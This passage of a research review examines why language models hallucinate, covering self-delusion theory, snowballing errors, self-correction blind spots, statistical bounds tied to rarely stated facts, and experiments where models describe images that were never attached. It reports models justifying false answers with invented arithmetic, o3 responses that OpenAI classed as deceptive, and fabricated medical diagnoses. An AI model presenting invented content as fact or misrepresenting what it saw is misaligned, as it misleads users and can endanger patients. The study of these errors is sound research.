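If the argument is right, the plausible-continuation explanation is partly wrong about what models lack. Self-delusion requires a model to infer something about a speaker's state, so a system that represented nothing about speakers would be immune to it. A person who says "3 July" normally had the date in mind first, whereas the model chooses the words and then infers from them what their author must have known.

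This gives the intent claim a more specific role in hallucination than the philosophical arguments do. But a model that settled on 3 July before writing it could be just as confident if it kept no record that the date was a guess. Self-delusion explains why the model might build on its first false statement without any sign of doubt, but not the statement itself, which comes from not knowing the birthday.

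### What would remove the effect

Self-delusion requires a hidden cause, such as the arrangement of the boxes, that determines both the expert's choice and the result. If the prompt includes the prize's location, the model's choice adds no information, and both calculations give the same prediction. Clues in the context weaken the effect, and Ortega and colleagues think it could be negligible in many practical settings. By this reasoning, a model summarising an attached article should be less vulnerable than one asked for a stranger's birthday without any information about that person.

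When the information stays hidden, one proposed remedy is counterfactual teaching. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, samples one, and continues from it. An expert who can see the hidden information then shows what they would have done at that point, and training penalizes the model if it gave the expert's action a low probability. The model's earlier actions were guesses, so they provide no evidence about the hidden information, and the model learns not to treat them as if they did.

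This method needs an expert during training. Recorded text can't replace the expert because, when the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

Reinforcement learning might be an easier remedy. If the model opens boxes at random, half of its choices lead to a frog. In the new training data, P(O = +1 | A = 1) is one half, the correct value. Douglas and colleagues argue that retraining a model on its own actions removes self-delusion without an expert, if the environment supplies feedback.

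Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on a game in which a player flips switches to open a padlock with a 15-bit code. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, including five bits that changed from game to game. A small network trained on their games predicted that its own guesses would open the lock. When the researchers then trained it on games it had played itself, with the failures labelled, their measure of self-delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the network had learned that its guesses could fail but still lacked the values of the five changing bits.

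When a language model states a wrong birthday, it gets useful feedback only if someone who knows the answer grades it. A reward for text that people like to read might not penalise the error at all. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output goes back into the training text without such feedback, further training will confirm its delusions.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In practice, language models do often follow one false statement with others that support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, demonstrated this in two models that are now long out of date, GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

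- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, where the answer was always yes;
- whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, where it was always no;
- whether a list of 12 flights connects one city to another, where it was also always no.

Zhang and colleagues expected that models could not work out the answers in a single step. Yet ChatGPT began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time. ChatGPT got about 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 17%, and both justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 wasn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685.

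Zhang and colleagues then asked the models about each false claim in a new session, for instance whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 identified 87%. This supports the unused-signal explanation, because the models could often reject a claim they had made. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because every claim in this check was false and a general tendency to answer "no" would have raised them.

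These results are consistent with self-delusion. Someone who writes that 9677 isn't prime has usually found a factor, and GPT-4 continued as though it had found one. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the models answered every senator question correctly and made far fewer mistakes on the other questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

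Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar pattern in long factual answers from the newer Qwen3 models. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model was still more reliable overall. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. Errors could also cluster because some parts of a topic are more obscure than others. Chakrabarti reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by looking only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

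Chakrabarti also measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible next words. The spread jumped at the start of an unsupported claim and halved within one token. This pattern is consistent with a model treating its own guess as settled, but any model would also show it after writing a date such as "3 July", because the words after a date are easier to predict than the date itself.

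Snowballing has simpler explanations that involve no inference about a speaker. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes it to learned associations between sequences of words, which get stronger when the wrong answer is already in the context. Models also rely on false statements they didn't make. *PHRBench* (2026) added either true or false background information to the prompts of 18 models, and accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower with the false information. To find out whether a model treats its own words differently, a researcher has to keep the words the same and change who appears to have said them.

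### Correcting an earlier statement

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made this comparison. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or, using a technique called prefill, at the start of the model's own reply. The simplest errors were of the kind "1 + 1 is 3". Tsui then calculated a "blind spot" for each model:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in model's reply) / P(correct | error in user's message)

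Here "correct" means the model reached the right final answer despite the error. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning, so these models recovered roughly a third as often when the error appeared to be their own.

Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should give its own words less weight as evidence than a user's. The models Tsui tested did treat the two differently, but they corrected the user's errors more readily than their own. Conversational habit may be part of the reason, since a user who proposes an answer is inviting a check. Tsui blames the training data, because the example conversations that developers use to train ordinary assistants almost never include expressions such as "wait" and "hold on", and so provide few examples of an assistant correcting itself. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no further training, reduced the models'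 blind spot for their own errors by 89.3%.

Tsui also moved errors that models had made naturally into the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, far less than in the 2023 experiment, which used questions chosen to produce easily checked claims. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how many errors a model could have caught, but they suggest that the snowballing results aren't typical of ordinary mistakes.

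Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, examined the internals of models to find out why they leave errors uncorrected. They collected wrong answers that the models contradicted when asked about the same fact in another way. For example, a model might answer Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, but name a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They then let the models continue writing after the wrong answers. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters took back between 1.5% and 26% of the answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

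Yang and Jia trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones, then applied it to the hidden state at the end of each answer the models gave to a different set of questions. The probe often classified wrong answers as true, and it predicted whether a model would retract an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. When Yang and Jia steered the hidden states towards "false", the models retracted more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones. Steering towards "true" almost eliminated retractions.

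This complicates the unused-signal explanation. The signal that Yang and Jia found does affect the output, but just after a wrong answer it often has the wrong value, even though the model can produce the contradicting fact elsewhere. Self-delusion would explain this if writing the answer caused the wrong value. But the signal may already have had the wrong value and led the model to write the answer, and a probe applied only afterwards can't distinguish these possibilities.

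Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did better in Tsui's test, where their blind spot was small and in some cases negative. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that ordinary models correct themselves mainly after an obvious contradiction or a failed check, whereas reasoning models also go back to earlier steps when nothing looks wrong. Going back without such a prompt matters for self-delusion because an invented date usually contradicts nothing in the text.

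Reasoning models still don't reliably correct themselves. The models in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) could identify irrelevant passages almost perfectly, but struggled to recover when the same passages appeared in their own reasoning. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to maths problems and found that the model had built on an early mistake in 89% of them. Since the sample contains only wrong answers, it doesn't show how often models recover from such mistakes.

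The visible reasoning can also be misleading, because an error that stays in the text doesn't always determine what follows. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases while a planted error remained uncorrected in their reasoning. They explicitly corrected the error less than 6% of the time.

### Whether reinforcement learning is the remedy

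Most reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning or on the output of models that were, so their results might seem to confirm Douglas and colleagues' argument. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced some or all of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate ordinary models were at the hundredth turn, including larger ones. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

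Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to produce the right result instead of the most likely continuation. But they found that the models' reasoning never referred back to the earlier answers, and that deleting the history helped ordinary models as well. The reasoning models may therefore have ignored their earlier words without learning anything about how reliable those words were.

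Tsui's results show that a model can improve without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which contained corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. But the examples came from reasoning models, so reinforcement learning may have helped indirectly.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested the remedy more directly. Uncorrected mistakes earlier in a conversation lowered the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% on maths problems and 40% on coding problems. Nam and colleagues then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Training on conversations without mistakes didn't solve the problem. Models trained on conversations with artificial mistakes performed 43% to 60% better in the presence of errors than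 models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

A reward for correct answers therefore isn't enough. The model also has to practise continuing from mistakes, much as counterfactual teaching makes it continue from its own guesses. But Nam and colleagues used mistakes by users as well as by assistants, so their models may have learned to distrust the conversation in general, rather than to treat their own words as weak evidence. The training results also come mostly from problems where a model can check an earlier answer by working it out again. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday, so the most it could learn in that case is that the date it gave was a guess.

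## Why an accurate predictor still errs on rare facts

The wrong birthday that sets off self-delusion has a statistical explanation. The explanation depends on how often facts appear in the training text, and it applies even to a model that predicts that text very well.

### Predicting text and stating facts

A model that predicts text accurately can still state false facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday. People do write posts like this, so a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But if a model generates new posts of the same kind, almost all of them will be false, because the people it names probably didn't eat those lunches in those places.

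The argument covers arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday or what they ate for lunch, which a model can learn only from text that states them, but not systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which follow from rules that a model could learn from other examples.

Kalai and Vempala also assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, the world doesn't change, and each document states at most one fact. If a model still makes errors under these ideal conditions, bad training data can't be the only cause.

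### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Suppose the training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Ana's birthday, three give Ben's, and Chloe's, Dev's and Eva's appear once each. How likely is it that the next such statement will be about someone new?

One way to estimate the chance that the next statement is about someone new is to hide each of the ten statements in turn and check whether the other nine mention the same person. They do for every statement about Ana or Ben, but not for the single statements about Chloe, Dev and Eva. Three of the ten statements would therefore have been new, so 30% is a reasonable estimate for the next one.

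This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's:

probability that the next fact is new ≈ (number of facts that appear exactly once) / (number of statements)

Three of the five people appear only once, but the estimate is 3/10, not 3/5, because the denominator is the number of statements. Kalai and Vempala call this fraction the monofact rate. For a large random sample, it is close to the true probability of a new fact, however the facts are distributed.

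Now suppose that a model learns from these ten statements and generates birthday statements of its own, mentioning new people as often as the source does. About 30% of its statements will be about people whose birthdays it never saw. It can only guess their dates, so each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and the expected rate of false statements is:

0.3 × 364/365 ≈ 0.299

A model that only repeated the ten statements would make no errors. But it would be a bad predictor, because it would give no probability to the new people who appear in 30% of future statements.

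### The bound for calibrated models

Kalai and Vempala turned this reasoning into a theorem. With a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here M is the monofact rate, C is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true statements, H is the number of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are negligible when false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the training set is large. A calibrated model therefore hallucinates at about the monofact rate or higher.

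To define calibration in the sense used here, we group statements by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if each group has the same total probability under the model as in the source text. A model can therefore spread a stranger's birthday evenly over 365 dates and still be calibrated, even though only one of those dates would ever appear in the source. Calibration requires the model to mention strangers' birthdays about as often as the source does, but not to have learned the dates.

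The theorem also assumes that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This suits birthdays better than it suits science, where some untested ideas are much more promising than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a model could almost never state a new truth under this assumption. They replace it with a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true. If r is the ratio of expected discoveries to expected falsehoods among the frontier statements a model generates, then:

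α/(1 − α) ≤ r ≤ β/(1 − β)

If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model will produce an average of one falsehood per discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models on data about materials and gene regulation, and found that models made more correct discoveries when more of their training facts appeared only once. Training data with many such facts, which leads a model to invent birthdays, may therefore also help it propose a new material.

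Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem's predictions on small models whose training data they could control. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item from the previous one alone, on lists of actors, films, directors and years. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate ended below the monofact rate, but miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate.

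They then trained T5-Small, a small and now dated language model, on invented biographies with a monofact rate of about 28%. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times to make the model less calibrated. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, although accuracy on direct questions stopped improving. The repetition concentrated the model's output on facts it had already learned well. But in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's assistants, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

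### From generating statements to judging them

Kalai and Vempala's theorem leaves out questions and the answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues include both by comparing generation with judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements to be judged are valid ones drawn from the training text, and the other half are drawn at random from all plausible false ones.

The test works with any base model, without further training. Let E be the set of plausible false statements and |E| its size. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as invalid otherwise. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364.

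Kalai and colleagues prove that:

err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms are as follows:

- err is the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- err_test is the share of the test that the threshold rule gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. For one birthday it is 1/364, or 2/364 if "I don't know" also counts as valid.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. If A is the set of statements above the threshold, p(A) is their total probability in the training text and q(A) is their total probability in the model, then δ = |q(A) − p(A)|.

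The proof handles the rule's mistakes above and below the threshold separately. The mistakes above it are false statements that the rule accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so these mistakes contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_test.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the rule rejects. If they make up a share m of the test, they make up 2m of the training text, because valid statements are half of the test. The model must then give a total probability of at least 2m − δ to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. False statements must therefore have a probability of at least 2m − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding this to the result for false statements above the threshold gives the bound.

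A stranger's birthday shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. Suppose a model gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_test is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

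For a whole set of arbitrary facts, the bound again depends on how many appear only once. If s is the share of training examples that give an answer found nowhere else in the data, and N is the number of examples, then with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion examples about birthdays, s at 20% and δ at 0, the error rate is at least 18.9%. This bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would almost certainly be no more than about 20%. That model memorises every birthday in its training data, guesses at random for everyone else, and abstains as often as the training text does.

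The bound is useful in practice only if δ is small, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 50% to the statements above the threshold, but their total probability in the training text is only 40%. Scaling the model's probabilities for these statements down would make it a better predictor. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the training loss changes when this scaling begins, so a model with a large δ could still be improved easily. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this argument, although they test a different kind of calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

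### What the bound implies about validity signals

The bound applies to every base model, whatever its hidden states contain, so a high error rate on rare facts is not evidence for the validity claim.

Suppose a base model has a perfect internal record of which birthdays appeared in its training text, and it has to continue the words "Her birthday is" for a woman whose birthday is not in that record. People who write those words nearly always follow them with a date, so the model has to spread its probability over dates to predict the text well. If it used the record to abstain, its predictions would get worse. Kalai and Vempala remark that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy. They consider this consistent with studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's own internal states or answers.

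The birthday example also shows that detecting which answer is true differs from detecting whether the model knows the answer. If the training text never gives a person's birthday and offers no clue to it, no hidden state can encode which date is true. But a hidden state could still encode that the person is unfamiliar, and that would be enough for the model to abstain.

The threshold rule provides some evidence against the validity claim, because it gets information about validity from the model's own probabilities. The bound can be rearranged to give:

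err_test ≤ (err + |V|/|E| + δ) / 2

If a base model generates falsehoods 10% of the time and the other terms are negligible, the rule is wrong on at most 5% of the test. A base model that rarely errs must therefore contain information that distinguishes valid statements from random false ones.

This information may not be much use as a warning, though. The test uses random falsehoods, but users need warning about the ones the model is likely to produce. The rule accepts a popular misconception if the model gives it a high probability. Probability also depends on how often people mention something, so a true but obscure statement may fall below the threshold. The rule also requires an estimate of the number of plausible false statements, which is easy to make for birthdays but not for dissertation titles.

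### Errors that rarity does not explain

Kalai and Vempala don't think their theorem explains why models invent references to publications. Authors want people to find their work, and even uncited papers often appear on their authors' CVs and in several indexes. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training text, although developers try to remove duplicates. By the same reasoning, the theorem may not explain the three invented titles for Kalai's dissertation. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause of false references, since a model's parameters must store many other kinds of information.

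They also see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document the user supplied. A system that can check statements against the document can discard those that fail. The theorem therefore does not explain errors about material in the prompt.

The more general bound of Kalai and colleagues also covers some errors unrelated to rarity. A model may be too simple to make a distinction, however much data it has. Trigram models, for example, predict each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after both, and likewise "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

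Kalai and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers about the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in the same category. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out and finds the one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference came from the model and not from missing facts.

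### What "inevitable" means

Researchers have called hallucination inevitable in several senses. In 2024, Xu and colleagues argued for one of them from the theory of computation. In outline, they go through all possible computer programs and choose a set of correct answers that differs from the output of each one. Their strongest result is that, for some set of correct answers, every program is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

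In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept this result but deny that it explains the errors people encounter in practice. An infinite set can have a tiny probability. If someone picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, the chance of picking a number above 10 is only 1 in 1,024, even though there are infinitely many such numbers.

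With enough correct training data, an algorithm can provably make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. The algorithm used in the proof memorises questions and answers. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough training set will contain nearly every question anyone is likely to ask.

Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data needed could be enormous. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Their result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's theorem, because the monofact rate falls towards zero as the training data comes to cover almost everything. But the result offers little help with a stranger's birthday that appears in one obituary or nowhere at all.

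In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied a more abstract problem. An adversary chooses a language (here, a set of valid strings) from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, an algorithm has to produce a valid string that the adversary hasn't revealed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that if the languages in the collection can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors.

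Panigrahi and colleagues found that larger collections form a hierarchy based on the lowest error rate an algorithm can achieve, which can be any rate above 0% and up to 100%. For another collection, every algorithm makes infinitely many errors, but they can become so infrequent that the error rate falls to zero, as it would if errors occurred only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. These results don't set a minimum error rate for real models. Languages with finite written definitions can always be numbered, so an algorithm can handle any collection of them with only finitely many errors.

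The result most relevant to abstention comes from Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If the training data contains only true statements, a model that hallucinates must innovate. Das and Srivastava prove that the reverse is almost always true as well, under Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are at most K true statements and |U| unseen ones, then:

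P(the model hallucinates | it innovates) ≥ 1 − K/|U|

The proof starts with any unseen statement that the model might generate. At most K of the |U| unseen statements are true, so the chance that this one is true is at most K/|U|. With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, an innovating model has at most a 0.1% chance of never hallucinating.

Bad calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination. A model that always gives 3 July as a stranger's birthday is badly calibrated but still wrong for about 364 of every 365 strangers. In this framework, a model is certain to avoid errors only if it never makes statements that aren't in its training data. But the framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the training text could produce it. If the source is Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination, so the result exaggerates the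 risk for models that can work out new truths from rules.

None of these theorems implies that an assistant must invent birthdays. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It makes no errors, and they conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. But the system is not calibrated in their sense. If people in the training text always answer a question about a birthday with a date, a model that always abstains gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, while its frequency in the text is 0. Then δ is 1, and the bound no longer requires any errors.

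A model that abstains when it doesn't know may still be very well calibrated in the ordinary sense, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. It just no longer gives dates as often as people do. Post-training could in principle teach a base model to abstain in this way, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, argues that common tests discourage it by rewarding guesses.

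To abstain only when necessary, a model has to distinguish the facts it has learned from those it hasn't. The database system does this by checking whether a question is on its list. A language model has no such list, so it would need some internal signal that a person or fact is unfamiliar. Post-training would then have to teach the model to use that signal when deciding whether to answer.

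## Experiments that remove the context or invent the subject

Researchers have looked for such a signal by leaving out an image or document that a question depends on, or by making up the question's subject, and checking whether the model's response points out the problem. The statistical argument about rare facts gives no reason to expect models to overlook a missing image.

### Images that nobody attached

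Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any images (*Mirage*, 2026). One question was what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including brain scans, handwriting, paintings and satellite views. The models were 2025 versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, and they received no further instructions. GPT-5 judged the responses, counting one as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

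The leading models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting detail.

A model's description of an image that the user never sent is a hallucination, because it presents a false statement as fact. More narrowly, it is a confabulation, because it fills a gap in the input. Asadi and colleagues instead call it a mirage and distinguish it from hallucination, because the model invents the input itself, not just a detail of it, and may still reach a correct answer.

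The rates rose further when the researchers added a type of instruction common in image tests, telling the model to base its statements on "the visual evidence in the data". Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction implies there is visual evidence, so it may have made an image seem more likely.

In the companies' own chat apps, the models mentioned the missing image more often, which Asadi and colleagues attribute to extra safeguards. The mirages returned when the message included "Number of attachments: 1". The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, using a similar false statement, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but the model named diseases more often than it gave those two results combined. The diseases included melanoma and a kind of heart attack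 that needs immediate treatment. These results don't show how often a model would invent a disease after an ordinary failed upload, because the prompt claimed that an image was attached.

High mirage rates fit the context claim, but they fit the unused-signal explanation equally well. Let A be whether the input includes an image, H the model's hidden states and Y its reply. A can affect Y only through H:

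A → H → Y

If H contains no information about A, or the rest of the computation ignores that information, the model will describe an image whether or not there is one. Someone who sees only the replies can't tell these two cases apart.

We learn more when a model does object. If it mentions a missing image more often when the image really is missing, H must contain some information about A, because the reply has no other source for it. The models in the Phantom-0 test objected or expressed doubt in a substantial minority of cases. They would presumably do so less often with a clear image attached, although Asadi and colleagues didn't report that comparison. This counts against the absolute form of the context claim, at least for those models.

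### Correct answers without the image

Models can also score well on image tests without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames, and calculated:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On individual benchmarks they kept 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

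These scores include lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly without images and 65.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 67%. Random guessing would score 20%, so without images the model kept (43.9 − 20) / (65.5 − 20), or about 53%, of its advantage over chance, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to require an image.

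A model can guess many of the answers from the questions alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since it couldn't see the X-rays, it must have learned patterns in the questions and answer options.

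The benchmark results are weaker evidence than Phantom-0 about whether a model detects that an image is missing. The multiple-choice prompts required the model to select exactly one answer, so even a model that always detected the missing image would have had to choose an option or break the instruction.

### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without the images. In one, they used the usual benchmark prompt, as though the images were there. In the other, they also told the model that the image was missing and that it should make its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower with the guessing prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the usual prompt did better in 23 subjects and the guessing prompt in five, with two ties.

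The model appears to have two modes. When it guesses, it relies cautiously on obvious clues in the question, but when it behaves as though an image were present, it also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark.

An invented description can't contain information about the real image. The extra correct answers must therefore have come from the wording of the questions or from what the model learned in training, and both were also available under the guessing prompt. So the comparison shows that the prompt affects how much of this information the model uses.

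This doesn't show that there are two separate mechanisms inside the model. The added text changed several things at once: it included a statement that the image was missing, an instruction to guess and a request for a reason. Smaller changes to the prompt also affect accuracy. Gemini-3-Pro did better on two benchmarks without images when the prompt included the benchmark's name, even though the name had no bearing on whether an image was there.

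Andreas's account of text prediction suggests a simpler explanation that needs only one mechanism. People who write that they are guessing are probably wrong more often than people who report what they can see, so a model that infers an author's state from the text would give worse answers after an instruction to guess.

A researcher could separate these explanations by telling the model that the image is missing without telling it to guess, or by telling it to guess when the image is there, and then comparing the hidden states. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference, and their comparison covers only one model.

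### Training a model to report a missing image

OpenAI had found the same problem in its own models before the Phantom-0 results. In a test reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. It classified 87% of the responses from its reasoning model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% for the newer gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which here would presumably include answering as though the model had seen the chart.

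The improvement followed training in which OpenAI removed important content, including images, from users' requests and rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't do the task. Such a reward works only if the model's hidden states distinguish requests with missing content from complete ones. That distinction may have existed before the training, or the training may have created it.

The benefit was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are unanswerable for various reasons. There, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. Versions of GPT-5 were also among the models with high mirage rates on Phantom-0. The tests used different questions, graders and reasoning settings, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that a model that does well on charts may still fail on X-rays or licence plates.

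Newer models may also be worse at noticing missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health. OpenAI lists this as a weakness when information may be missing, although GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2 overall on the criteria that revealed it.

### Whether the absence of an image leaves an internal trace

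In a typical model that accepts images, one network converts the image into a series of vectors, which the software places before the user's text. If the user attaches no image, these vectors are absent, so the hidden states almost certainly differ in some way that a probe could detect. It is less clear whether the model compares the request with the input and represents the mismatch.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for traces of mirages in the hidden states of two open models, with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. They asked each question with and without its image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the one given with the image as mirage-like, assuming that the model hadn't relied on the image. If the model objected when the image was missing, they labelled the response given with the image as not mirage-like.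 They then paired responses that had opposite labels but answered slightly different wordings of the same question about the same image.

A simple probe identified the label correctly 72% of the time in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one. Chance was 50% for both. Accuracy rose to 92% and 77% when the probe used the difference between the two hidden states in a pair. A classifier that used only the words of the responses did worse than these difference probes.

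Every hidden state in this experiment came from a run with an image, so the probes didn't test whether a model detects that an image is missing. Ben-Levi and colleagues recorded the states after the model had written its response, and they couldn't observe directly whether it had used the image. Their results suggest that the hidden states differ depending on whether the model relied on the image or ignored it. They propose that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false internal representation of an image, but they haven't tested this by manipulating the hidden states.

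The input often contains enough information to catch the error. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples, including questions paired with unrelated or blank images, and found mirage rates of 57% to 75%. A separate system that measured how well each image matched its question reduced the rate to 7.5% by withholding suspicious answers. That system didn't use the models' hidden states, so the result shows only that an outside check can work.

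*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes the problem to training data that never pairs a question with an absent or mismatched image, so the model never learns what to do in that case. Further training eliminated mirages for blank images, but it also made the model refuse some questions with valid images. The remaining errors involved real images of the right kind that didn't match the question. These are harder to recognise than blank images because one chest X-ray looks much like another, and a model may have little to indicate that it has the wrong one.

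### Missing documents and missing objects

Models also invent missing text. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) created tasks that require three pieces of text and removed one. For example, a model might have to use an article to judge how well a response answers a query, without being given the response. They call the resulting errors "intent hallucinations". The intent is the user's, so the results don't directly bear on whether a model has communicative intent.

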